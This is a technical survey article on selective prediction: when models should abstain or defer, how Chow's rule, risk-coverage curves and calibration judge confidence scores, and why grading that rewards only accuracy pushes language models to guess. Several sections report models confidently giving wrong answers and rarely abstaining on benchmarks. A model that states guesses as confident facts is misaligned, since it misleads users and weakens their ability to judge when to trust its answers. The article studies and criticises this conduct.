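# Learning to abstain versus learning to predict: when a model's uncertainty can be trusted for safe deferral

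## Deferral, confidence scores and how they are judged

Selective prediction is the branch of machine learning that studies models that can decline to answer. A model abstains when it gives no answer, and defers when the case then goes to a fallback, which may be a person, another model or a safe default action. This is useful when a wrong answer does far more harm than a slow one, as in screening eye scans for disease or driving a car that can hand control back to a human. It depends on a signal that an answer is likely to be wrong, available before anyone acts on it. Researchers look for this signal in four places: the confidence of a model trained only for accuracy, a deferral decision that the model learns directly, confidence reports that training rewards for honesty, and statistical guarantees from outside the model.

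One of the oldest worked-out cases of deferral is a machine that reads cheques, which C. K. Chow of the Burroughs Corporation analysed in *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions* (1957). A magnetic head scans numerals printed in magnetic ink, a circuit turns the scan into a short list of voltages, and the system must either name the character or reject it. Because of worn print and electrical noise, the voltages rarely match the ideal pattern for any numeral. A misread digit passes through unnoticed, whereas a rejected one goes to a rescan or a clerk, which takes time but does no other harm. Some errors are also more serious than others. Chow remarked that reading a four as an asterisk may matter less than reading it as a nine.

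### Coverage, selective risk and the curve between them

The cheque reader has two parts, and El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, gave them the form that most later work uses. A predictor f takes a case x and produces an answer f(x). A selection rule g takes the same case and produces 1 (give the answer) or 0 (abstain). Coverage is the average of g, meaning the share of cases that the system answers itself. Selective risk is the average loss on those cases alone:

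selective risk = E[loss(f(x), y) · g(x)] / E[g(x)],

where y is the true answer and E stands for the average over all cases. If every mistake counts as 1, selective risk is simply the error rate among answered cases. A reader that answers 900 of 1,000 characters and gets 9 of them wrong has a coverage of 90% and a selective risk of 1%.

In practice, the selection rule nearly always compares a confidence score with a threshold. The system answers if the score reaches the threshold and otherwise abstains. The score is a number given to each answer, higher when the answer is more likely to be right. The procedure that produces the score, whether inside or outside the model, is called the confidence estimator. Each threshold gives a coverage and a selective risk, and plotting these pairs across thresholds gives the risk-coverage curve.

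*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) plots such curves for image classifiers. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the network got about 6.5% of images wrong when it answered every time. The confidence score was the network's largest output, which is the number it assigned to its predicted class. The error rate fell to 4.9% at 96% coverage, 1.5% at 85% and 0.9% at 79%. On ImageNet, a much larger and harder collection, the paper compares this score with one that measures how much the output varies when parts of the network are switched off at random. At 60% coverage, the error rate was 10% with the first score and more than 20% with the second. Both scores were used with the same network, so the entire difference came from the scores. Only comparisons at the same coverage are fair, because almost any system can lower its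 error rate by answering less often.

The right-hand end of the curve, at full coverage, gives the ordinary error rate. El-Yaniv and Wiener asked how much coverage is possible at the other end, where no errors are allowed. They assumed that there is no noise and that some rule in a known set of candidates labels every case correctly. Their strategy keeps all the candidates that fit the training data and answers only when they all agree. With a finite set of candidates, the rejected share shrinks in proportion to one over the number of training examples. But with an infinite set, even for linear classifiers, there are distributions of cases on which a system that answers only when certain has to reject everything. Very low risk may therefore require giving up nearly all coverage, even without noise.

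To compare scores without choosing a threshold, researchers often report the area under the risk-coverage curve, where smaller is better. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, interpret this area as the expected selective risk when coverage is picked uniformly at random. The area depends on the predictor's accuracy as well as the quality of the score, so an accurate predictor has a small area even with a mediocre score. A common correction, which *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) applies to language models, subtracts the area for an ideal ranking, where the model abstains on every error before any correct answer.

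Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, object that even the corrected area depends on accuracy, and that the area gives too much weight to confident errors. For example, if two of ten answers are wrong and the confidence score ranks them last, the area is about 0.03. If the error in ninth place moves to first, the area rises to about 0.30, because that error now counts at every coverage level and makes up all of the risk at the lowest. Traub and colleagues prefer to divide the accepted errors by all cases, answered or not. On that measure, the same move raises the area from 0.03 to 0.11. They compared the two measures on 13 confidence scores and six datasets, and the ranking of the methods changed substantially on five datasets.

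Whether the heavier weight is a flaw seems to depend on the use. Someone who plans to run a system at 10% coverage has good reason to care about an error in the most confident prediction. Because uses differ, applied studies tend to report particular operating points alongside the area. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a benchmark on screening for retinal disease, reports the error rate at 90% coverage and the largest coverage at which the error rate stays within 5%.

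### Chow's rule

Choosing a point on the curve requires a price for each outcome. Let a right answer earn 1 point, a wrong answer lose L points and an abstention earn 0. If p is the chance that the answer is right, the expected score for answering is

p − L(1 − p) = (1 + L)p − L.

This is above zero, and so better than abstaining, exactly when p exceeds L/(1 + L). Chow's version is more general. It assigns a loss to a correct recognition, a rejection and a misreading, and rejects when the probability of the most likely character falls below (misreading − rejection)/(misreading − correct). With losses of −1 for a correct recognition, 0 for a rejection and L for a misreading, this threshold is also L/(1 + L). Chow proved that no other rule with the same rejection rate makes fewer errors.

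| Penalty L | Answer only if p exceeds | Expected score for answering at p = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | +0.70 |
| 4.5 | 0.82 | +0.175 |
| 9 | 0.90 | −0.50 |

An answer with an 85% chance of being right is worth giving under the first two penalties but not under the third. The rows differ only in the penalty, and the model is the same throughout.

Developers now use this arithmetic to reward language models in training. *TIAR* (2026) points out that the common scheme of +1, −1 and 0 fixes the threshold at one half for all questions. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) trains with a penalty of a little over 9, so that answering has a better expected score than abstaining only above 90% accuracy. Others choose the threshold first and derive the scores from it. For a threshold τ, *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) gives 1 − τ for a right answer, −τ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining,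 so that answering has an expected score of p − τ. This is Chow's scheme with every score divided by 1 + L. The penalty for a threshold t is L = t/(1 − t), which is easy to get wrong. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), which states such rules to language models in the prompt, corrects a 2025 preprint that had paired a threshold of 75% with a penalty of 2 points. The penalty should have been 3, because a penalty of 2 sets the threshold at 67%.

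Chow later worked out how the rule trades errors against rejections in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). The largest chance of error that the system tolerates in an answer, t, is 1/(1 + L). Every answered case has a chance of error of at most t, so the selective risk is also at most t, and usually well below it. Chow also showed that t is the marginal rate at which rejections remove errors. With L = 9, t is 0.1, so about ten of the last hundred cases that the system rejects would have been errors, and the other ninety would have been answered correctly. The first rejections remove the most errors per case, and each further cut of the same size in the error rate requires more rejections than the one before.

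Chow also showed that the error rate can be calculated from the rejection rates alone, without checking any answers. The calculation adds up the changes in the rejection rate as the threshold t moves, weighting each change by t. It assumes that the probabilities are true. Chow suggested testing this assumption by comparing the predicted curve with the observed one. If they disagree, the model of the data is wrong.

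The rule depends on that assumption. Franc and colleagues proved that three different goals (minimum total cost, maximum coverage for a given risk, minimum risk for a given coverage) all lead to the same kind of policy, a threshold on the true chance of error, with a random choice needed at most for ties. But a real system has only an estimate of that chance. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's single threshold no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimates contain errors, and proposed separate thresholds for separate classes. These could help if, for example, the cheque reader's scores run too high for eights but not for threes, because any single threshold would then accept too many doubtful eights or reject too many good threes. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* makes a related point about rewards, that a scoring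 rule gives a model an incentive to abstain at the right level but does not ensure that the model has the true probability.

### Calibration and ranking quality

An estimate of p can be poorly calibrated or rank answers poorly, and these two faults are largely independent. Scores are calibrated if they match how often answers are right, so that about 70% of answers with a score of 0.7 are right. Ranking quality is the degree to which right answers score higher than wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) defines as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

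Two invented models show how far apart these properties can lie. Both are right on 80% of cases.

Model A gives every answer a confidence of 80%, and 80% of its answers are correct, so it is perfectly calibrated. But its confidence scores are useless for selection, because any threshold accepts either all its answers, with 20% errors, or none. Its AUROC is 0.5, because ties count as one half under the convention stated in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026).

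Model B assigns a confidence of 0.99 to every right answer and 0.98 to every wrong one. Its AUROC is 1, and a threshold of 0.985 gives 80% coverage with no errors. But the model is badly miscalibrated, because its answers at 0.98 are never right and its average confidence of 98.8% is almost 19 points above its accuracy.

Suppose the engineers apply Chow's rule with L = 9 and take the scores at face value. Model A always reports 0.80, which is below the threshold of 0.90, so it abstains on every case and scores 0. Model B's scores are all above 0.90, so it answers every case and scores 0.8 − 9 × 0.2 = −1 point per case. Model B does worse even though it ranks cases perfectly and model A cannot rank them. If the engineers have a few hundred cases with known answers, they will find the gap between 0.98 and 0.99 and set the threshold there, and model B will then score 0.8 points per case. No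 amount of such data helps model A, because rescaling a constant gives another constant.

Good ranking is therefore harder to get than good calibration. This is why Geifman and El-Yaniv require an ideal confidence score only to put cases in the right order, and leave the threshold to a separate step. Calibration still matters when someone reads the score as a probability, or when the stakes change from case to case and nobody can refit the threshold each time. The repair of model B assumes that the cases with known answers resemble future cases.

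### Ambiguous cases and unfamiliar ones

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons for a model to decline a case. Ambiguity rejection covers regions where the model cannot recover the right relation between input and answer. This can happen because the input is unclear, such as a smudged numeral that could be a three or an eight, or because the model is too simple, such as one that can only draw a straight boundary where the true one curves. More training data of the same kind fixes neither problem. Novelty rejection covers inputs unlike anything in the training data, which may come from a broken sensor, a new population, a gradual drift in conditions or someone trying to fool the system. Ruggieri and Pugnana (2025), in *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know*, mention a medical system that declines patients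 younger than those in its training set.

A single score may flag ambiguous cases but miss novel ones, as Chow's own formula shows. To get the probability that a pattern is a three, the character reader multiplies the likelihood that a three would produce the pattern by how common threes are, then divides by the sum of the same products over all characters. Suppose there are only threes and eights, equally common, and the head passes over an ink blot. A three would produce such voltages once in a million times and an eight once in a billion. The probability of a three is then 1,000/1,001, or 99.9%, so the reader answers, even though neither character plausibly made the mark. The division keeps only the ratio between the two likelihoods and discards the fact that both are tiny.

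Most modern classifiers also learn the probability of each answer given the input, which doesn't measure how usual the input is. Hendrickx and colleagues conclude that such models support ambiguity rejection but not novelty rejection. A detector that measures how densely the training data surround a case can catch novel inputs but miss ambiguous ones. Smudges between three and eight, for example, may be very common in the training data, so the detector accepts them as familiar. A model of inputs and answers together could in principle support both kinds of rejection, but it is hard to estimate well when there are many input features.

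Risk-coverage curves can mislead because test data usually come from the same source as training data and so contain few novel cases. Hendrickx and colleagues note that the test set has to include examples of the kind of rejection being studied. Without novel cases, an excellent curve is evidence that the model rejects ambiguous inputs well, but almost no evidence that it rejects novel ones.

### What a trustworthy signal has to do

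A signal used for safe deferral must rank errors below correct answers. If it doesn't, as with model A, no threshold will help, because deferring more often withholds the same proportion of right answers as wrong ones.

A confidence score also has to let users set a threshold that gives the error rate they can tolerate. If a hospital can tolerate 5% errors among the scans that a system reads alone, the threshold should deliver about 5% in use, not 2% or 12%. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* tunes a threshold for each of a range of target error rates and reports the average gap between the target and actual error rates on test data. A score can rank predictions well overall and still do badly on this measure if it is unreliable in the narrow band of high confidence where a cautious system operates.

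Both properties have to hold on new kinds of input. Distribution shift, a difference between the cases met in use and those used to train the model or set the threshold, can spoil the ranking. It can also leave the ranking intact but move the scores, so that the old threshold is no longer right. The second failure is milder, since the threshold can be reset using fresh cases with known answers. But somebody has to notice the failure first, and wrong answers with high scores are easy to miss.

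The signal must also resist incentives to misstate it. This matters when training shapes the score or the abstention itself, and hardly at all for a cheque reader, whose probabilities come from a fixed calculation. Chow's formula gives the simplest example. If L is 0, a wrong answer is penalised no more than an abstention, and the threshold drops to 0. Training under that scheme gives a model no incentive to abstain, however doubtful the case. For reported confidence, the standard remedy is a proper scoring rule, under which stating one's true belief as a probability earns the best expected score, though that belief may still be inaccurate.

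Even a perfect signal of the model's own errors leaves one condition open, which concerns the fallback. Chow's rule gives rejection a fixed value, but a human who takes over a case may also get it wrong. Let q be the chance that the fallback is right on this particular case, and c the cost in points of consulting it. If the fallback's mistakes cost the same L points, deferring beats answering when

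q − p > c/(1 + L).

With L = 9 and c = 0.5, deferring is worthwhile only if the fallback's chance of being right is at least five percentage points higher than the model's. According to Ruggieri and Pugnana, most methods for deferring to people therefore try to estimate whether the person is more likely than the model to be right, rather than whether the model is likely to be wrong. A person's average accuracy is the wrong value for q because the deferred cases are not typical. For example, a specialist might read 95% of all scans correctly but only 70% of those on which the model is uncertain. If the model would have been right on 80% of these uncertain scans, deferring them lowers the average score from −1 to −2 points per scan, before subtracting c for asking the specialist. A safe default action worth 0 points, such as calling the patient back for a second scan, would score better than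 either.

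## What training for accuracy does to a model's confidence

The easiest place to look for a signal of when to defer is a model trained only for accuracy, because it already attaches a probability to everything it produces. Researchers disagree about how much of the signal survives that training. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, a group at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, argue in detail that rewarding accuracy alone pushes language models to guess. They presented the argument in a preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), and revised it for Nature in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). They define a hallucination as a plausible falsehood that a model states with confidence.

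Developers build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant, partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. The argument is that pretraining produces errors even when the text contains none, and that the tests that guide post-training then favour guessing over abstaining.

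### Why pretraining produces errors

Kalai and colleagues compare two tasks, writing a valid response and judging whether a given response is valid. Their judging test is an even mix of valid responses, drawn from the training distribution, and errors, drawn uniformly from all the plausible ones. Any language model can take this test. It calls a response valid if it gives that response a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of plausible errors. They prove that

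error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in judging) − V/E − δ,

where V is the number of valid responses and δ is a calibration gap, explained below.

The factor of two comes from the even mix. An error that the model wrongly calls valid makes up 1/(2E) of the judging test, but the model writes it with a probability above 1/E, which is more than twice as much. Now suppose that valid responses the model wrongly calls invalid make up 40% of real text, and therefore 20% of the judging test. A calibrated model also puts 40% of its own output below the 1/E threshold. Valid responses below the threshold can account for at most V/E of its output, since there are only V of them with a probability of at most 1/E each, so nearly all of the 40% must be errors.

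The bound is most severe for birthdays. A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". Suppose the person does not appear in the training data and the model has learned only that a date should follow, so it gives each date a probability of 1/365. That is below the threshold of 1/364, so as a judge, the model classifies every date as invalid. It is wrong only about the true date, but that date makes up half the test, so its judging error is 50%. With no calibration gap, the bound gives a writing error of at least 1 − 2/364, or 99.5%. The actual writing error is 364/365, or 99.7%.

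An overall error rate also depends on how many questions are like this. Alan Turing devised an estimate of the unseen from the seen: the chance that the next draw is something new is roughly the share of draws so far that occurred exactly once. Kalai and colleagues define the singleton rate as the share of training examples whose question occurs just once with an answer. For facts that follow no pattern, they prove that the error rate can't fall much below the singleton rate. If 20% of birthday facts occur once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The exact bound, which holds with 99% probability, is

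error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where N is the number of training examples. With δ at zero, a billion examples leave 18.9% of the 20%, but a million leave less than 8%.

A model with a good memory correctly recalls the facts it saw only once in training. Its errors fall on facts that never appeared there, and the singletons serve only to estimate how many of those there are. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* shows this with a learner that nearly attains the bound. The learner memorises every answer in the training data. On other questions, it abstains as often as the training text does and otherwise picks an answer at random.

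When that learner names a date, a memorised date has a probability of 1 and a guessed one has 1/365. It gets about a fifth of birthdays wrong, but deferring whenever the probability is below a threshold between those two numbers would catch every error. So this part of the argument explains why a pretrained model writes falsehoods, but it gives no reason to think that the model's probabilities can't be used to detect them.

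A model's confidence gives less warning of other errors. If the training text repeats a falsehood, the model learns to give it a high probability, because pretraining fits the model to the text whether or not the text is true. Invented references are also hard to explain with the birthday account. Books and articles tend to appear many times in training data, so their singleton rate should be low, yet models have been known for making up citations. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to poor representation, meaning that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would.

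### Pretraining and calibration

The gap δ is the difference between the model's output and real text in the share of responses to which the model gives a probability above the threshold 1/E. If these responses make up 70% of what the model writes but only 60% of real text, δ is 0.1.

Pretraining tends to close this gap. It minimises the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the text that occurred. In the example, multiplying the probabilities of all those favoured responses by about 0.64, then rescaling everything to add up to 1, lowers the share the model gives them from 70% to 60% and reduces the loss. Kalai and colleagues show that the slope of the loss with respect to this multiplier, at a multiplier of 1, has magnitude δ. If δ is not zero, some rescaling would lower the loss, and training should already have made such a simple improvement, provided the model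 is flexible enough to represent it.

This is a weak form of calibration, as they acknowledge. It applies to a single threshold, and a model that gives every response the same probability satisfies it without having learned anything. It also compares the model with its training text, whereas a deferral system needs to compare the model with the truth. The two comparisons give the most similar results when a question has a few fixed answers and the training text is mostly right.

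In OpenAI's 2023 plots for GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, the pretrained model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions with options A to D were close to how often its answers were right. After reinforcement learning, the probabilities no longer matched that frequency well. The plots are old and cover only one model and one question format. They also don't show that right-or-wrong grading caused the change, because GPT-4's reinforcement learning used human preferences between answers. And because they measure calibration rather than how well the probabilities rank right answers above wrong ones, they don't show whether a new threshold would have fixed the problem.

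Earlier results on image classifiers were mixed. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo et al., 2017) found that the deep networks of the time were overconfident, although their training minimised the same kind of loss. The rescaling argument does not rule this out, because it applies only to the data that the training fits. A network that labels nearly all its training images correctly can keep lowering its loss on them by becoming more confident, but that confidence is too high for new images, on which it makes more mistakes. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer et al., 2021) found that newer image networks were better calibrated, including some of the most accurate, so a network can be accurate without being overconfident.

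*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, by Kadavath and colleagues (2022), is the best-known evidence for optimism about language models. It found that large models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format, and could often estimate whether their own answers were right. Kalai and colleagues cite this as evidence that a model's replies about itself and its internal activations both carry signals about factual accuracy. They object to what happens to those signals once a model has to compete on benchmarks.

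### Grading that never rewards abstention

Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. In the terms of Chow's rule, the penalty L is 0, so the threshold for answering is also 0. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never a model's best response under such grading, whatever its beliefs. An abstention always scores 0. The number of candidate responses is finite and at least one earns the point, so some candidate must have a nonzero chance of being right, and giving it has an expected score above 0. For an unknown birthday, a guess has an expected score of 1/365 of a point.

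Because this holds whatever the model believes, a score-maximising model would never abstain, even if it had a better sense of its own uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten evaluations featured on influential leaderboards in mid-2025 to find out how common such grading is.

| Benchmark | Content | Grading | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | Multiple choice | None |
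| MMLU-Pro | Exam questions in many subjects | Multiple choice | None |
| IFEval | Following explicit instructions | Automatic checks | None |
| Omni-MATH | Olympiad mathematics | Match with a reference answer | None |
| WildBench | Real user chats | Language model, on a 10-point scale | Partial |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 23 varied tasks | Multiple choice or exact match | None |
| MATH, level 5 | Competition mathematics | Match with a reference answer | None |
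| MuSR | Multistep reasoning | Multiple choice | None |
| SWE-bench | Repairs to real software | Tests pass or fail | None |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in dozens of fields | Multiple choice or match | None |

Even WildBench may favour bluffing over admitting uncertainty. Its rubric gives 3 or 4 points to a response that doesn't help the user, which would include "I don't know", and 5 or 6 to a fair response that contains factual errors.

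The table is good evidence of what leaderboards reward. The further claim that this is why models guess is based on the observation that developers choose data, methods and finished models by their scores. That seems plausible, but it is an inference, because neither version of the paper reports training the same model under two kinds of grading and comparing the results.

A comparison of two OpenAI models shows that models with similar accuracy can differ greatly in how often they give wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues tested o4-mini and the newer GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, first with the plain question and then with an instruction never to abstain.

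| Model | Instruction | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | None | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | None | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | Always guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | Always guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

On the plain questions, o4-mini gets more right than GPT-5-mini but makes more than three times as many errors. An earlier run, which OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) takes from the GPT-5 system card, shows the same pattern, with o4-mini 24% right and 75% wrong and the newer model 22% right and 26% wrong. With the instruction to guess, GPT-5-mini gets more right than o4-mini.

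The two GPT-5-mini rows also give a rough test of how well the model chooses when to abstain. Without the instruction, it answered 36.8% of the questions and got 43% of those right. With the instruction, it answered another 61.7% of the questions, but its score rose by only 5.8 points, so it got about 9% of the extra questions right. This assumes the first group of answers did not change between the runs, which is only approximately true. The model was therefore abstaining on questions that were much harder for it. But it was still wrong on 57% of the questions it chose to answer, a high selective risk for a system that had declined nearly two thirds of its cases.

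### Missing information, silence and incentives

A model can make confident errors for different reasons. It may have no information that separates the wrong answer from a right one, it may have that information but not express it in the answer, or its training may have given it no incentive to express it. Better rewards directly address only the third cause. They can also help with the second if training has some signal to work with, but they can't supply missing information.

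Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open-source model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. The differences between the replies show that the model had no settled answer, but no single reply indicated this.

In their larger experiment, Kalai and colleagues tested the same idea as a safeguard on four leading models from 2025. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice, independently, and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, the system gave the first answer, and otherwise it abstained. The error rates below are derived from the published scores by subtracting the right-minus-wrong score from the share of right answers.

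| Model | Right, before and after the check | Wrong, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

For GPT-5, the check withdrew answers to about 37% of the questions. About four fifths of the withdrawn answers were wrong, compared with fewer than half of all its answers before the check. So the model's behaviour contained usable information about its errors that a single answer did not reveal. But the check lowered accuracy for all four models, so a developer who compared systems by accuracy alone would have rejected it.

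The last column shows that between 9% and 20% of questions still got a wrong answer after the check. In most of these cases, the model had judged two of its own wrong answers to be consistent. Another signal, perhaps from the model's internal activations, might catch some of these errors. But the most likely explanation for them is missing information, and no change to the scoring would help by itself.

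A model's size does not determine whether it has this problem, because recognizing the limits of one's knowledge can take less ability than knowing the answers. In OpenAI's example of a question in Māori, a small model that knows no Māori can simply abstain, while a model that knows some has to judge how confident to be in its answer.

### Frontier models in late 2026

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a newer benchmark that does penalise errors. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, from law to software engineering. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and abstentions count as 0, so the penalty for an error is L = 1. At the launch in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025), the testing company behind the benchmark, reported that even the best models scored only slightly above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus led because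 it gave few wrong answers, while the OpenAI and xAI models ranked where they did because of higher accuracy.

Scores have since risen a lot. On one 2026 leaderboard from Artificial Analysis, GPT-5.5 ranked first on accuracy but third on net score, with 20 points against 33 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On a later one, GPT-6 Astra ranked first with 44, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 43. Artificial Analysis' current leaderboard, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, uses harder questions, and Claude Fable 5.2 leads it with 67. That model dates from 9 November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

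Accuracy and net score together give the share of wrong answers, to within a point or so.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Wrong, as a share of all responses not right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (harder questions) | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% |

The number of errors fell steeply, but the share of questions without a full answer hardly changed, so most of the gain between the two Claude models seems to come from knowing more rather than abstaining more. When Fable 5.2 lacks the right answer, it still gives a wrong one more than half the time. Its results are very good at a penalty of 1 point, but at a penalty of 9 the same answers would score −0.29 points per question, which is worse than never answering.

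The last column of the table gives what Artificial Analysis calls the hallucination rate, which differs enormously between developers. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4, Carbon and Argon, have a rate of 4%, so pressure from accuracy leaderboards evidently doesn't force every frontier model to guess. But a low rate doesn't prove that a model's uncertainty is a good signal, since a model that abstained on every question would score 0%. The lowest rate on Artificial Analysis's earlier leaderboard was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

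A developer can also move a model along this trade-off from one version to the next. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model abstains less often than Mythos 5 and gives more right answers and more wrong ones. The accuracy figures alone would show only an improvement, but its net score on the benchmark's public questions was 0.57 on a scale from −1 to 1, slightly below Mythos 5's but within the margin of error.

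A company's hallucination rate is hard to interpret unless the company states what total the errors are divided by. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reported that the hallucination rate in OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra changed from 4.2% to 2% on launch day, while the rate for the older GPT-5.6 Sol changed from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI described the changes as fixes to give the best estimate of performance. Neither Astra figure can be compared with Gemini's 4% unless both companies divide errors by the same total. For example, Fable 5.2 answered 12% of all questions wrongly, but those same wrong answers make up 57% of its responses that weren't right.

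### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues want established benchmarks to penalise errors. They prefer this to another specialised hallucination test, which developers could ignore while competing on the usual benchmarks. Each question would state a confidence threshold and the corresponding penalty under Chow's rule. Some human exams have long worked this way, including India's engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT.

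Stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question matters for two reasons. Developers would never agree on one correct penalty, since a made-up acronym does less harm than a made-up weight limit for a lift. And if the penalty is hidden, whether a cautious or a bold model scores best depends on which penalty was chosen. When the question states the penalty, a single model can in principle be best at every level, by guessing when wrong answers carry no penalty and abstaining when the penalty is high.

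In the SimpleQA experiment, Kalai and colleagues found that stating the scoring rule with the questions was enough to raise each model's score. With a penalty of 1, Grok 4 rose from 0.02 to 0.22 points per question, GPT-5 from 0.05 to 0.18, Claude Opus 4.5 from 0.07 to 0.14, and Gemini 3 Pro only from 0.43 to 0.46. The consistency check now raised every model's score at every penalty, including zero, where a modified version picked the better of two answers instead of abstaining, so a developer comparing such scores would have kept the check.

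The remedy falls short at higher penalties. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models without the check scored below zero, although the question stated the rule. Each would have scored higher by abstaining every time. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that more than a quarter of the answers they gave were wrong, even though answering was worthwhile only above 75% confidence. At a penalty of 9, more than a tenth were wrong. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough. We can't tell from these scores whether their internal confidence estimates were too high or whether the estimates were sound and the models failed to apply the rule.

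This test changed the questions, not the models' training. Developers had not necessarily trained any of these models on stated penalties, and a model trained that way might do much better. Mainstream grading has also begun to change. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that Artificial Analysis added *AA-Omniscience*, a test of recalling facts without guessing, when it revised its general index of model quality, an average of ten benchmarks. The rise in net scores since then fits the incentive argument, but it fits rising knowledge at least as well, because the share of unanswered questions changed so little between the two Claude models.

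Changing the grading therefore looks necessary where accuracy is the main target, because otherwise every useful abstention lowers the model's score. It is unlikely to be sufficient, since a penalty for wrong answers does not provide the estimate of p that Chow's rule requires. Kalai and colleagues also concede that users rarely state a confidence threshold. Someone who asks how many people a lift can carry does not specify a nine-point penalty for a wrong answer, so the model, or the system around it, has to infer the stakes from the question.

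## The case for training to predict and filtering by confidence afterwards

Developers can train a model purely for accuracy, attach a confidence score to each answer, and let whoever runs the system decide how high the score must be. The model then doesn't have to infer the stakes of a question. Accuracy-only grading also does less harm, because a filter outside the model withholds its guesses. This works ideally for the learner that memorises some birthdays and guesses the rest, since a threshold on its probabilities catches every error.

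### One strategy for three goals

Franc and colleagues gave this approach theoretical support by proving that the best strategy is to use the most accurate predictor possible and answer only when its chance of error is below a threshold. They showed that this strategy gives the lowest total cost, the largest coverage for a given risk, and the smallest risk for a given coverage.

Suppose that 60% of cases are easy, with a 1% chance of error, 20% are doubtful, with a 10% chance, and 20% are hard, with a 40% chance. If the target risk is 5%, the system can answer all the easy and doubtful cases, for a selective risk of 3.25%. It can also answer one in five of the hard cases, picked at random, which raises coverage to 84% and the risk to exactly 5%. The same policy gives the lowest risk at 84% coverage. If the penalty is 1 for an error and 0.2 for a rejection, the system answers the easy and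 doubtful cases and rejects the hard ones. Under all three objectives, the system accepts cases in order from the lowest chance of error to the highest, and the objective determines only where it stops.

A risk target limits only the average risk, so the system in the example meets its 5% target while giving some answers with a 40% chance of being wrong. Someone who finds that unacceptable can instead set a penalty for rejection, which caps the risk of every answer.

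Two changes that could be made to any selective system show why the result holds. Replacing its predictor with the most accurate one, while answering the same cases, can't raise the expected number of errors. If the system answers a hard case and rejects an easy one, swapping them lowers the risk and keeps coverage the same. The best system therefore answers cases in order of their chance of error, starting with the lowest.

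Swapping cases works for any predictor, as long as the threshold applies to that predictor's own chance of error. Swapping predictors requires the stronger assumption that a single predictor is best on every case. If a model has limited capacity, improving its accuracy on some cases may lower it on others, and it would then make sense to accept lower accuracy on the cases that the system will reject anyway. Like Chow's rule, the result also assumes that every rejection carries the same penalty.

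In practice, nobody knows the true chance of error, r(x). Franc and colleagues therefore define a proper uncertainty score as any function s that puts cases in the right order:

if r(x) < r(x′), then s(x) < s(x′).

The score can be in any units, because developers can set the threshold afterwards using cases with known answers. To the extent that an ordinary trained model can supply such a score, developers don't need a separate training objective for abstention. Researchers have several ways of extracting a score from such a model.

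### Class probabilities, ensembles and checkpoints

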